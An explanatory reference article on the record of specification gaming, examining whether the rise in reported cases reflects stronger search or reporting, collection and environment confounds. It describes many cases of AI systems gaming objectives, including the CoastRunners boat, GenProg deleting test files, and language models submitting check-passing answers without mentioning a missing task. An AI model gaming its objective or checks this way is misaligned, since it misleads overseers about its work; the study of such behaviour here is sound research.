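# Reporting bias, environment complexity and other confounds in the record of classical specification gaming

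## What is the record of specification gaming, and why does it seem to show a rise?

Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compared it to a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework but does not learn the material. Researchers, hobbyists and journalists have described cases in computer programs since the 1980s, and published cases became much more frequent in the late 2010s. Some readers take that growth as a sign that stronger learning systems find more flaws in their objectives, and less obvious ones. Whether the cases support this reading depends on what else changed over the same decades.

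### How a program comes to game its objective

Most of the cases come from two techniques. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulation, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions.

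Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate programs or designs. The researcher writes a fitness function that scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the best candidates with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

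Both techniques have access only to the score, not to what the designer had in mind, and designers can seldom score exactly what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers count clicks or watch time instead. The score that training maximizes is called the proxy reward, and the measure of what the designer wanted is called the true reward.

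Gaming becomes possible when the proxy reward and the true reward rank behaviours differently. A policy π collects a proxy reward P(π) and a true reward T(π). If another policy π′ has P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π), then moving from π to π′ looks like progress during training but makes the real result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a theoretical paper, calls a proxy hackable when it allows such a reversal, and adds that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a reversal exists depends on the objective and the environment, and a particular search may or may not find it.

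### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

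The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Here the game score is the proxy reward, and success in the race is the true reward. The loop in the lagoon is an exploit, a particular way of gaming a particular objective or environment. It is also a latent exploit, one that the environment allows whether or not anyone has found it, because the placement of the targets made it possible from the start. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to reward shaping, which means giving some reward on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. The points for targets made circling the best policy available, so the learning algorithm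 was not at fault. A weaker algorithm that never found the lagoon might have followed the course and collected targets as it passed them, and nobody would have had reason to doubt the score.

The boat race is weak evidence of how often specification gaming occurs, because Clark and Amodei described one agent in one game and did not report how agents behaved on the rest of the benchmark.

### What the record consists of

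The record of specification gaming is a mixed body of documented cases. One of the oldest concerns Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built to invent its own rules of thumb, or heuristics, and rate each one's worth. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat noticed a new heuristic whose rating kept rising although it did nothing useful. It found the program's most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

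Ten years later Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly over the ground, hoping they would develop limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, they instead evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. The same collection includes GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs software bugs. When GenProg's score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files, one candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores.

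Other cases never appeared in a journal and come from sources such as YouTube videos, a game developer's blog, a bug report, a comment on the forum Hacker News, and a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back. From about 2018 people gathered these reports into lists, and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had counted around 60 examples.

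A copy of their spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, holds 62 entries. Sorted by the year of the original source, they fall as follows.

| Year of source | Entries | Entries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1990–1999 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2000–2009 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2010–2014 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2019 | 37 | 7.4 |
| 2020–2021 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No date | 1 | – |

The record seems to show a rise because more than half of its entries have sources from 2015 to 2019, including 15 from 2018 alone. Researchers also trained much larger neural networks by reinforcement learning in those years, so it is natural to connect the rise with larger networks.

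The table lists entries by year of publication, which can be long after the gaming occurred. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents in a class competition in 1997 is listed under 2018, when Lehman and colleagues published the story. The fall after 2019 is another reason to read the table with care. The copy has no entries from 2020, but agents probably didn't stop gaming their objectives that year.

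### More exploits, or subtler ones?

People who see a trend in the record tend to conflate the claim that stronger search finds more exploits with the claim that it finds subtler ones, which a designer would be less likely to foresee or notice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, makes a version of the claim about number, predicting that reward hacking was likely to become "more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent technical text, makes the claim about subtlety. It acknowledges that the problem is older than modern methods but says that deep neural networks make it more dangerous because they can discover unintuitive strategies.

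The number of cases and their subtlety can change independently. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable language models game their tests in more sophisticated ways, but calls the results "mixed" on whether they do so more often. For the classical record, the growth in the table is only in the number of cases, and later cases are not obviously subtler. A 1997 entry describes an evolved circuit that exploited physical peculiarities of the chip and needed a disconnected logic gate to work, while a 2018 entry describes a simulated pancake robot that threw the pancake as high as it could to keep it off the ground for longer.

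Krakovna and colleagues gave an argument that would support both claims. Suppose a designer specifies a task almost correctly. Some intricate behaviour may still earn a high score while differing a great deal from the intended solution. A poor algorithm cannot find this behaviour and ends up with something closer to what the designer wanted. A very good algorithm might find it, and a slight error in the specification that was harmless with the poor algorithm would then become serious. They conclude that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. Stronger search would produce more exploits because it can reach more of them, and subtler exploits because the intricate ones are the last to come within reach.

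Something similar could happen within a single training run. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* points to simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward. If an agent learns these first, its designers may come to trust the proxy, and the true reward may then fall as training continues.

The argument depends on the exploit being harder to reach than the intended behaviour, and in many recorded cases it was easier. The DeepMind post opens with a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it. Lehman and colleagues remark that for evolution, too, a loophole is often simpler than the desired outcome. Weak search can find such exploits, and stronger search might abandon them if the intended behaviour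 scores higher and was previously too hard to learn. The DeepMind argument shows how stronger search could lead to more gaming, but not how many latent exploits are hard to reach.

### What else changed

Testing either claim requires a measure of search strength. Pan and colleagues use the term optimization power for the range of policies that a search can effectively explore, which depends on model size, training length, and the precision of the agent's actions and observations. The spreadsheet has columns for each case's title, description, authors and source, but none for these quantities. Anyone who infers a trend in optimization power from the list is therefore using the date as a proxy for it.

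The date is hard to interpret because many other things changed along with it. A confound here is a factor that changes along with optimization power and could produce the same pattern in the record. The prediction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already includes one, environment complexity, because it has agents and environments growing more complex together. If exploits multiply as both grow, we can't tell from the count alone which was responsible. Krakovna and colleagues likewise expected researchers to make more incorrect assumptions as tasks grew too complex for anyone to consider every detail, which is a reason to expect more exploits even if the algorithms don't improve.

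The rise has at least four possible explanations besides stronger search. Newer environments may each contain more latent exploits, so that a search of constant strength would find more of them. More people may be training agents and watching what they do, and so noticing a larger share of the exploits that occur. Researchers may have become more willing to publish behaviour that they would once have fixed as a bug without reporting it. Collectors of examples may have become more active, adding old or obscure cases that nobody had written down or looked for. These explanations could all be true at once, and stronger search could still have a real effect. Experiments that hold the environment fixed can separate some of them, but Pan and colleagues, who ran a set of these experiments, wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had been widely observed and "not yet systematically studied".

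The answer matters because people already use the classical cases to reason about future systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites them as evidence that agents exploit subtle errors such as bugs in their training environments, then describes hypothetical systems that manipulate stock markets or falsify experimental data for reward. Rogero describes a progression that starts with the boat race, moves to deliberate cheating, and ends with coordinated cyberattacks by language-model agents. Such extrapolations may be right, but the early part of the apparent rise supports them only if it reflects what the agents could do.

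Each explanation also has different practical implications. If optimization power drives the rise, a designer who trains a larger agent in an unchanged environment should expect new exploits, even where smaller agents behaved well for years. If buggier simulators drive it, testing the environment more thoroughly would help more than limiting the agent. If the record grew mostly because people noticed, published and collected more cases, gaming may have been about as common in 1994 as in 2018, and the record is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. Reporting could also hide a real increase, because researchers may stop writing up exploits once they become routine. The list would then level off while the behaviour spread.

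## How could reported exploits multiply if agents were no better at finding them?

For an exploit to enter the record, somebody has to run an experiment in which it is possible, and an agent has to use it. Somebody then has to recognise the behaviour as gaming and describe it publicly, and a collector has to come across the description and add it to a list. The record grows faster if any of these steps becomes more common, and most of them have little to do with how well agents search.

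### From a flaw to an entry in a list

The number of entries one would expect is a product of six factors:

expected entries = projects × latent exploits per project × P(found) × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(collected)

The formula is original to this reference. Each P is a probability that applies only to exploits that got through the previous step, so P(noticed) is the share of found exploits that somebody recognises, and P(reported) is the share of recognised exploits that somebody describes in public. With these definitions, the multiplication is correct for averages even when the steps influence one another.

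OpenAI's researchers noticed that their boat was circling and wrote about it, but researchers probably notice many exploits that they never write about. Lehman and colleagues write that people in their field tend to see such results as a frustrating distraction, so they fix the bug or change the experiment and tell the story at conferences. Even a story that researchers submit to a collection may be left out. The same team chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and not all of the 32 were about gaming.

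Optimization power affects the product mainly through P(found). But P(found) also depends on how hard the exploits are to reach, so it could rise without any improvement in search if newer environments had easier exploits.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers run 100 projects in an early period and 300 in a later period of the same length. The later environments are more complicated, and each contains twice as many latent exploits. Researchers also watch their agents more closely and publish more of what they see, and people who collect examples search more thoroughly. The chance that an agent finds any given exploit stays at 0.3.

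| | Early period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Latent exploits per project | 2 | 4 | × 2 |
| P(found) | 0.3 | 0.3 | × 1 |
| P(noticed) | 0.5 | 0.7 | × 1.4 |
| P(reported) | 0.1 | 0.2 | × 2 |
| P(collected) | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 |
| Expected entries | 1.5 | about 40 | × 27 |

In a hypothetical early period, there are 200 latent exploits. Agents find 60, people notice 30 and report 3, and collectors pick up one or two. In a later period, there are 1,200 latent exploits. Agents find 360, people notice 252 and report about 50, and collectors pick up about 40. The list grows about 27-fold, although agents find 30% of latent exploits in both periods and no single factor grows more than sixfold.

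In this example, agents find six times as many exploits in total and twice as many per project, because there are more projects and each environment has more flaws. But an agent faced with a given flaw is no more likely to find it than before. The remaining growth in reported exploits, a factor of about 4.5, comes entirely from people noticing, reporting and collecting more of them.

### Why the count cannot identify the cause

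Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The 27-fold increase becomes 3.29, made up of 1.10 from projects, 0.69 from latent exploits, 0 from P(found), 0.34 from P(noticed), 0.69 from P(reported) and 0.47 from P(collected). Someone who has only the list can see the total but can't tell how much each factor contributed.

A different history would give the same total. Suppose P(found) had doubled to 0.6 while researchers went on reporting only one in ten of the exploits they noticed. If the other factors change as in the table, the expected number of entries is again about 40. We therefore can't tell from the total whether agents became twice as good at finding exploits or did not improve at all, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

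Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and it is common in public health. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) examines tuberculosis in Brazil, where doctors must report every case but the system still misses some. If the true number of cases has an average of λ and each case has a probability π of being recorded, the recorded number has an average of πλ. A high λ with a low π therefore fits the recorded counts as well as a low λ with a high π. Telling them apart requires either some counts known to be complete or outside information about π. Inventory studies provided that information for Brazil, putting the detection rate between 84 and 91 percent for 2012 to 2014, but no such study has been done for the record of specification gaming.

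Stoner and colleagues also point out that when a variable is associated with higher counts, the data cannot show whether it affects the true number of cases or the reporting of them, so the analyst has to decide beforehand. For example, finding that larger agents appear more often in the record would not establish that they are better at finding exploits, because the laboratories that train the largest agents may also have more staff to watch them and more reason to publish. Size would then be associated with P(found), P(noticed) and P(reported) together.

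Better search can multiply the number of entries only so far, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If P(found) starts at 0.3, it can raise the number by a factor of at most 3.3, so a 27-fold increase would require at least an eightfold increase from the other factors. In the spreadsheet kept by Krakovna and colleagues, the yearly number of entries rose about ninefold between the 1990s and the years 2015 to 2019. Better search could account for all of that only if agents in the 1990s found fewer than about 11 percent of the exploits open to them. They may have, but the list doesn't contain the information needed to check.

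### How a real increase could stay hidden

By the same arithmetic, the number of reported exploits can stay flat while agents get better at finding them. Suppose the later period in the example is followed by a third, in which much stronger search doubles P(found) from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose also that many of the newly found exploits are subtle, so P(noticed) halves from 0.7 to 0.35, and that nothing else changes.

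Agents now find 720 exploits where they used to find 360, but people still notice 252, so the list again gains about 40 entries. The number of exploits in use that nobody has recognised rises from 108 to 468. Stronger search has produced more exploits and subtler ones, as the argument from the DeepMind post would predict, without changing how many entries the list gains.

This case matters because the two probabilities are naturally linked. Exploits that are hard for a search to reach are often ones that designers did not think of and so are less likely to check for. If that link is strong, the growth of a list of reported exploits could be a poor guide to optimization power even when reporting habits stay constant.

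### What delay does to the count

People can recognise an exploit years after an agent first used it, and this delay can make the count rise even if none of the factors change. The example so far has left out this delay by treating each exploit as either noticed in the same period or never noticed.

Suppose agents begin to use 10 new exploits every year, and each unnoticed exploit has a 20 percent chance of being noticed each year. In year 1, people notice 2 of the 10 on average. In year 2, they notice 2 of the new ones and 1.6 of the 8 left over, for a total of 3.6. The pool of unnoticed exploits keeps growing, so there are more to notice each year.

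| Year | New exploits | Discoveries in the year | Still unnoticed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.9 | 39.5 |

Let p be the chance that people notice an undiscovered exploit in a given year. The probability that they miss an exploit from year u for t − u years and then notice it in year t is p(1 − p)^(t−u). If a new exploits appear every year, summing over years 1 to t gives a(1 − (1 − p)^t) discoveries in year t. An observer who started counting in year 1 would see yearly discoveries more than quadruple in a decade and might well conclude that agents were getting better at gaming.

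With a simple delay like this, discoveries rise fastest at the start and level off as they approach the number of new exploits. The total increase can never exceed a factor of 1/p, which is 5 here. The real record instead has a few entries per decade for a long time and then a jump after 2015, so a constant delay does not explain that jump well on its own.

A delay in noticing exploits, followed by a burst of attention, would better explain a sharp rise in reports. Suppose agents produce exactly 10 new exploits every year, and after ten years the yearly chance of noticing each one rises from 20 to 60 percent, perhaps because the subject has become fashionable. About 36 earlier exploits would still be unnoticed. People would discover about 27 exploits in year 11, three times as many as the year before, then 17 in year 12 and 13 in year 13 as the backlog shrank. A call for old anecdotes has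 a similar effect on reporting, since it prompts researchers to report in one year stories they have known for decades.

### The same problem in records of introduced species

Ecologists have worked on this problem for over twenty years, because they want to know how fast foreign species are arriving in a region but can only count the ones somebody has found. The common claim that introductions to the United States were increasing rested partly on a rising rate of discoveries. Costello and Solow (2003), in *On the pattern of discovery of introduced species*, pointed out that discoveries also depend on how much people sample and how the new populations grow. *A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (2006) found that even constant rates of introduction and success would be expected to produce an exponentially increasing record.

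The formula for delay given above comes from *Evaluating an Invasive Species Policy* (Costello, Drake and Lodge, 2007), a study of the Great Lakes. Ships carry water as ballast and release it in port, along with any animals in it. In 1990 the United States began asking ships bound for the lakes to exchange this water in mid-ocean before arriving, and in 1993 it made the exchange compulsory. Discoveries of foreign species then went up, and some analysts concluded that the policy had not worked.

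Costello and colleagues modelled introduction and detection separately for the 24 animal species found between 1959 and 2000. Their best estimate was that introductions rose by 22 percent after the policy began, but the data were also compatible with a policy that had stopped every introduction and with one that had greatly increased them. The yearly chance of detecting a species could have been anywhere from 1 to 100 percent, so the average delay before detection could have been anywhere from zero to about 100 years.

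They then fixed the chance of detection at various values and estimated the policy's effect again. With a 2 percent chance of detection per year, the best estimate was that the policy had reduced introductions by 17 percent, and with a 50 percent chance, that it had increased them by 14 percent. Whether the policy appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the assumed chance of detection. Anyone who reads the gaming record as if people noticed exploits equally well in 1995 and 2018 is making the same kind of assumption, with less data to test it.

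An upward trend can remain after correction. Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the Rate of Species Introductions from the Discovery Record*, applied a model of this type to the San Francisco estuary and still found a large increase in introductions, from an estimated 0.3 in 1850 to 2.3 in 1995. McGeoch, Buba and colleagues, in *Invasion trends*, ran the same model on records of invasive plants from individual countries and found that introductions were speeding up in some, steady in others and slowing down in others. A rising count is therefore compatible with several underlying trends, including a real rise.

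The comparison with species has limits. An introduced species usually stays where it is and multiplies, so it tends to become easier to find. An agent may exist only for the length of an experiment, and if nobody watched it closely or kept the recordings, its exploit may never come to light unless another agent finds it again. Popular environments are more like the lakes, because the latent exploit remains in the software and each new project is another chance to discover it. The supply of new exploits in an environment may also run down, just as Costello and colleagues' model allows new arrivals to decline as fewer species are left to come. The product formula leaves out this effect, although lists normally include each exploit only once, so a hundred projects on the same video game would add fewer new entries than a hundred projects on different games.

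### What further data would separate the factors

The number of projects is, in principle, the easiest factor to correct for. The correction requires a count of all experiments in which gaming could have occurred, including those where it did not. Costello and colleagues had a comparable count in the number of ships entering the lakes. Traffic fell from about 1,000 ships a year to about 500 after the mid-1980s, so discoveries per ship rose more steeply than discoveries per year. Readers can't make the same calculation from a list of gaming cases, because it omits agents that behaved as intended.

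Using a fixed environment controls for latent exploits. If researchers run a weak and a strong search on the same simulator with the same reward, the flaws are the same for both, so any difference in how many they find must come from the search.

Holding P(noticed) constant requires a fixed detection procedure, which applies the same test to every run whether or not it looks odd. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) describes automated detectors applied to 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Of the episodes they flagged, 78.4 percent really involved gaming (precision), and they flagged 81.7 percent of the episodes that involved gaming (recall). These rates allow a correction. If the detectors flag 1,000 episodes, about 784 are genuine, and the true total is about 784 / 0.817, or 960. The correction assumes that recall stays the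 same, but recall would probably fall if stronger agents used subtler exploits. If the researchers also publish the result of every run, P(reported) and P(collected) no longer matter.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) combines all of these conditions in a study of language models. The researchers built eight settings, each with a known opportunity for gaming and a rule for counting it. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks described in text files, but one of the files is empty. A run counts as gaming if the model does not mention the missing description and submits an answer for that task that passes the automatic check. The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training, which included reinforcement learning on problems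 such as mathematics and coding. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent.

Changes in observers or publishing habits cannot explain those increases. It is less clear what about the models explains them, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance of gaming them. The design could also miss more complex behaviour, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge, because they deliberately chose exploits that demand little ability so that they could compare weak and strong models. A rule written in advance can measure how often agents take a known opportunity, but it would miss an increase in exploits that nobody foresaw.

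Researchers can no longer hold the environment or the detection procedure constant for experiments that ended decades ago. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019), which covers cases reported late and cases never reported, concludes, like the tuberculosis study, that the model cannot separate incidence from reporting without some observations of the true count. In the classical record, the nearest substitute for those observations would be a set of old projects whose researchers kept every run and could go through them again.

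Outside information on how hard people were looking for exploits would help. Buba, Kiflawi and colleagues (2024) tested four models on simulated discovery records in *Evaluating models for estimating introduction rates of alien species from discovery records*. When the chance of detection varied over time, as they think it usually does, adding external data on observation effort substantially improved the estimates. They also found that every model depended heavily on the length of the record and the number of discoveries per year, which is discouraging for a list of exploits that gained less than one entry a year in the 1990s. McGeoch and colleagues suggest the number of publications on the subject as a rough measure of effort, and researchers could similarly count papers on reinforcement learning and evolutionary search.

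Native species offer another kind of control. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* includes the dates on which people first recorded more than 500,000 native insect and plant species in various countries. Most of these species had been there all along, so the dates mainly reflect when somebody looked. Lehman and colleagues' collection contains a similar control. One of its four categories is for evolved solutions that were better than the researchers expected, and another is for solutions that resemble those in nature. Neither is gaming, but people have to notice, report and collect these cases just as they do cases of gaming. If such stories had multiplied as fast as stories of gaming, changes in observation and publishing would be the more likely cause of both increases. The control is imperfect, because stronger search should also produce surprising successes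 more often.

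## Who collected the examples, and what did they leave out?

A handful of people collected most of the classical cases. Joel Lehman and his co-authors asked researchers in one field for their stories. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gathered examples on a web page about a different problem. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind combined their collections with others in a single spreadsheet. None of them set out to measure how often gaming happens, and their choices affected how many cases the record holds and which years those cases come from.

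### A call for old stories

The 2018 collection grew out of a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a Michigan State University laboratory more than ten years earlier. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolution in computer programs. Anyone who had co-written a selected submission became a co-author of the paper, which gave researchers a reason to write down stories they had only told aloud. The organisers received 90 submissions and chose 32, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection.

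The method had the advantage of collecting stories from the people who ran the experiments, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. It also found cases that a literature search would probably have missed. For example, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. His evolutionary program put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model, the program found another arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A project that ends like this seldom leads to a paper, and the spreadsheet's only source for the case is the 2018 collection.

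Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why researchers had not published most of these stories. Many scientists think subjective experiences such as surprise don't belong in a paper. The surprising behaviour usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in the way of answering it. By convention, papers also describe the final successful experiments as if the researchers had run no others, and reviewers often penalise authors who break this convention.

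These habits bias the record in two directions. Researchers fix ordinary exploits and forget them, so the record understates how often gaming happens. They keep retelling the funny or ingenious ones, so it overstates how ingenious exploits usually are. Choosing the best 32 of 90 stories would have increased the overstatement. The organisers also wanted to convince biologists that digital evolution is creative, which gave them a reason to prefer stories in which the program looks clever.

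A single call for stories can also create a false trend, because people forget. Lehman and colleagues suspect that researchers have already taken many anecdotes with them into retirement. Suppose a field produces 10 memorable stories every year and loses 5 percent of its unpublished ones each year. A call in 2018 would then find about 9.5 stories from 2017, 6.0 from 2008 and 3.6 from 1998. The yearly number of stories would seem to have more than doubled between 1998 and 2017, although it had stayed the same.

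The spreadsheet's cases from this collection do not show such a rise. Of the 14, 13 can be dated by the original paper or by the event itself. Five are from 1994 to 1998, three from 2001 to 2008, and five from 2013 to 2015. The collection also describes a 2018 case involving a bug in the Atari game Q*bert, but the spreadsheet credits it to other people. Researchers had far more computing power in 2015 than in 1994, so if stronger search were the main cause of the growth in the record, one might expect more of these cases to be recent. But 13 cases is a very small sample, and some of the old ones, such as Karl Sims's falling creatures, may have survived because they were already famous.

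### How Krakovna's list grew

Krakovna published her list in April 2018, a few weeks after the Lehman collection appeared. She combined examples scattered across several lists into one table with a common format. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* includes a copy of her announcement, saved in March 2026. In the announcement, she thanks Branwen, Lehman, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others for their examples, and asks readers to submit missing cases through a public form.

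The list had 30 entries at its launch. Readers later contributed 20 more through the form, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. When the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it. She credited the people who made the earlier lists and those who used the form with the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. Ten hours is too little time to search decades of papers, so the list's coverage depended on what its contributors had happened to come across.

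She included only cases that fit the definition of specification gaming, leaving out behaviour that was merely surprising. Her announcement also limits the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This makes the list cleaner but removes the surprising successes that could have served as a control. It also tends to exclude mild gaming, in which an agent mostly does the task and gains a little from a flaw, because such a case is hard to call a clear hack.

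Krakovna used the list for research and for what she called outreach. She explained that people who hear about a single exploit tend to reply that the designer can just close the loophole. It is harder to say this about 50 exploits, most of which nobody foresaw. Examples for outreach need to be varied and memorable, but they don't need to be a representative sample.

The surviving copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is undated. It includes an entry from 2021, and a web index had stored it by April 2024. Its header links to a companion list on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. That term became common around 2022, so the copy probably dates from around then or later. It may still be older than the current list, because it has a single block of free text for each case, whereas Peter Vamplew helped Krakovna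 write more structured descriptions, according to the announcement saved by Longterm Wiki. Krakovna may also have added entries since the copy was made.

For most of its 62 entries, the copy names the person or collection that supplied the entry. The later column in the following table includes an undated tweet.

| Route into the list | Sources before 2015 | Sources from 2015 on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
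| Lehman and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Branwen, alone or with others | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Co-authors of the 2020 DeepMind post | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Anonymous submissions through the form | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other people, or no credit | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Total | 23 | 39 | 62 |

The collection built by asking a whole field for its stories supplied mostly older cases. Krakovna's co-authors supplied seven entries, all recent, and five came from Jan Leike. People tend to contribute what they have seen lately or what their colleagues are working on. A list compiled in 2018 by people at a reinforcement-learning lab would therefore contain many reinforcement-learning cases from around 2018, even if agents had gamed their objectives just as often in 1998.

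The total also depends on how the list's material is divided into entries. Agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek found several ways to exploit the simulator's physics. Some hiders removed the ramps from the play area, and some seekers moved around while standing on boxes. All of these exploits are one entry in the list, but a single 2018 paper has three entries, for agents that fooled a learned reward model in three Atari games. The 62 entries come from 52 sources, and the 15 entries dated 2018 come from 11.

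Krakovna intended the list to be comprehensive, but she and her contributors missed or rejected some cases in the collections they used. The copy lacks at least two of the Lehman anecdotes. In one, an evolved optical system scored twice as well as earlier designs but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In the other, the designers of a program-repair system limited how much processor time each repaired program could use, and the system produced programs that slept forever. The copy also lacks a bug reported in 2019 and mentioned on Branwen's page, in which bots in the shooting game Quake sped up their teammates by shooting them in the back.

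Branwen gathered his examples in a section of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay arguing that people worry too much about biased training data and too little about badly chosen objectives. He writes there that when the reward function is wrong, a better algorithm becomes more useless or more dangerous, "because the reward hacking scales". Readers now use the collected cases to support this claim about stronger search, which Branwen, one of the main collectors, already believed. His examples may still be accurate, but they are not an independent test of the claim.

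### The years around the launch

More than half of the dated entries are from 2017 to 2019, around the time the list was launched. The copy has 3 entries from 2015, 2 from 2016, 7 from 2017, 15 from 2018, 10 from 2019, none from 2020 and 1 from 2021.

Better agents might explain the increase up to 2018 but not the sudden stop, because researchers kept training larger agents with more computing power after 2019. If sources from 2020 had been added to the list at even half the rate of those from 2019, the expected number would be five, and the probability of finding none would be less than 1 percent.

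Old cases also stopped arriving. In April 2020 the list had around 60 entries, and the copy, made at least a year later, has 62. Changes in how agents behaved in 2020 could not have reduced the number of unreported cases from the 1990s. Either contributors had run out of old cases they knew about or they had stopped sending them in. Krakovna may have had less time for the list, or researchers who would once have sent in examples from simulated robots may have turned to language models. These explanations are all about how examples were collected, so the fall after 2019 is no evidence that gaming became rarer. By the same reasoning, the earlier burst of entries is weak evidence that gaming had become more common.

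Researchers also seem to have changed how they wrote about gaming. Branwen quotes a 1994 passage in which Sims presents his falling creatures as practical advice, in a sentence a reader could easily miss, saying that it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by simply falling over. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom, and it found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. They described this in a section called "Cheating the World Model", and the spreadsheet credits Ha with supplying the case. These are only two examples, but they suggest that by 2018 some researchers thought an exploit deserved its own heading.

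Online video probably helped too. Of the 39 later entries, 23 link to a video or an image, compared with 5 of the 23 entries from before 2015. A robot that slides along the floor with its legs locked together is much funnier to watch than to read about, and people who have seen the video are more likely to remember it when someone asks for examples. Before video was easy to share, researchers had to describe equally strange results in words.

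### More people training agents

More people were also in a position to notice exploits. Reinforcement learning attracted many new researchers after the mid-2010s, when deep neural networks learned to play Atari games from screen images and free software made standard environments widely available. Hobbyists could now train agents at home and post the results. Sorting the entries by technique shows approximately how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning, though a few cases are hard to classify.

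| Technique | Entries 1990–2014 | Per year | Entries 2015–2019 | Per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 15 | 0.6 | 10 | 2.0 | about 3-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.12 | 25 | 5.0 | about 42-fold |
| Other | 3 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.4 | about 3-fold |

Entries about evolutionary search roughly tripled, and four of the ten recent ones come from the Lehman collection, including the tic-tac-toe contest of 1997. Entries about reinforcement learning increased about 42-fold. The number of entries per reinforcement-learning project rose only if the number of projects grew by less than that.

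The figure of 42 is very uncertain because it rests on only three early entries: a bicycle that rode in circles, a football robot that vibrated against the ball, and a Lego robot that reversed along a straight track. Even if every entry were an independent event, a 95 percent confidence interval for the increase would run from about 13-fold to more than 200-fold. Several recent entries share a source, so the real uncertainty is larger.

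One could estimate a rate by dividing each year's entries by the number of reinforcement learning papers published that year. This would be better than counting entries alone because it would remove the growth that comes only from having more researchers. Bibliographic databases make the papers easy to count, but the result would depend on the search terms and on which conferences and preprint servers the database covers.

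Counting papers is still a poor substitute for counting experiments. A theoretical paper may involve no training at all, the 1998 bicycle paper studied one simulated bicycle, and a paper on Atari may test an algorithm on dozens of games and train it several times on each. Companies also run experiments they never publish, and hobbyists supplied several of the entries without writing a paper.

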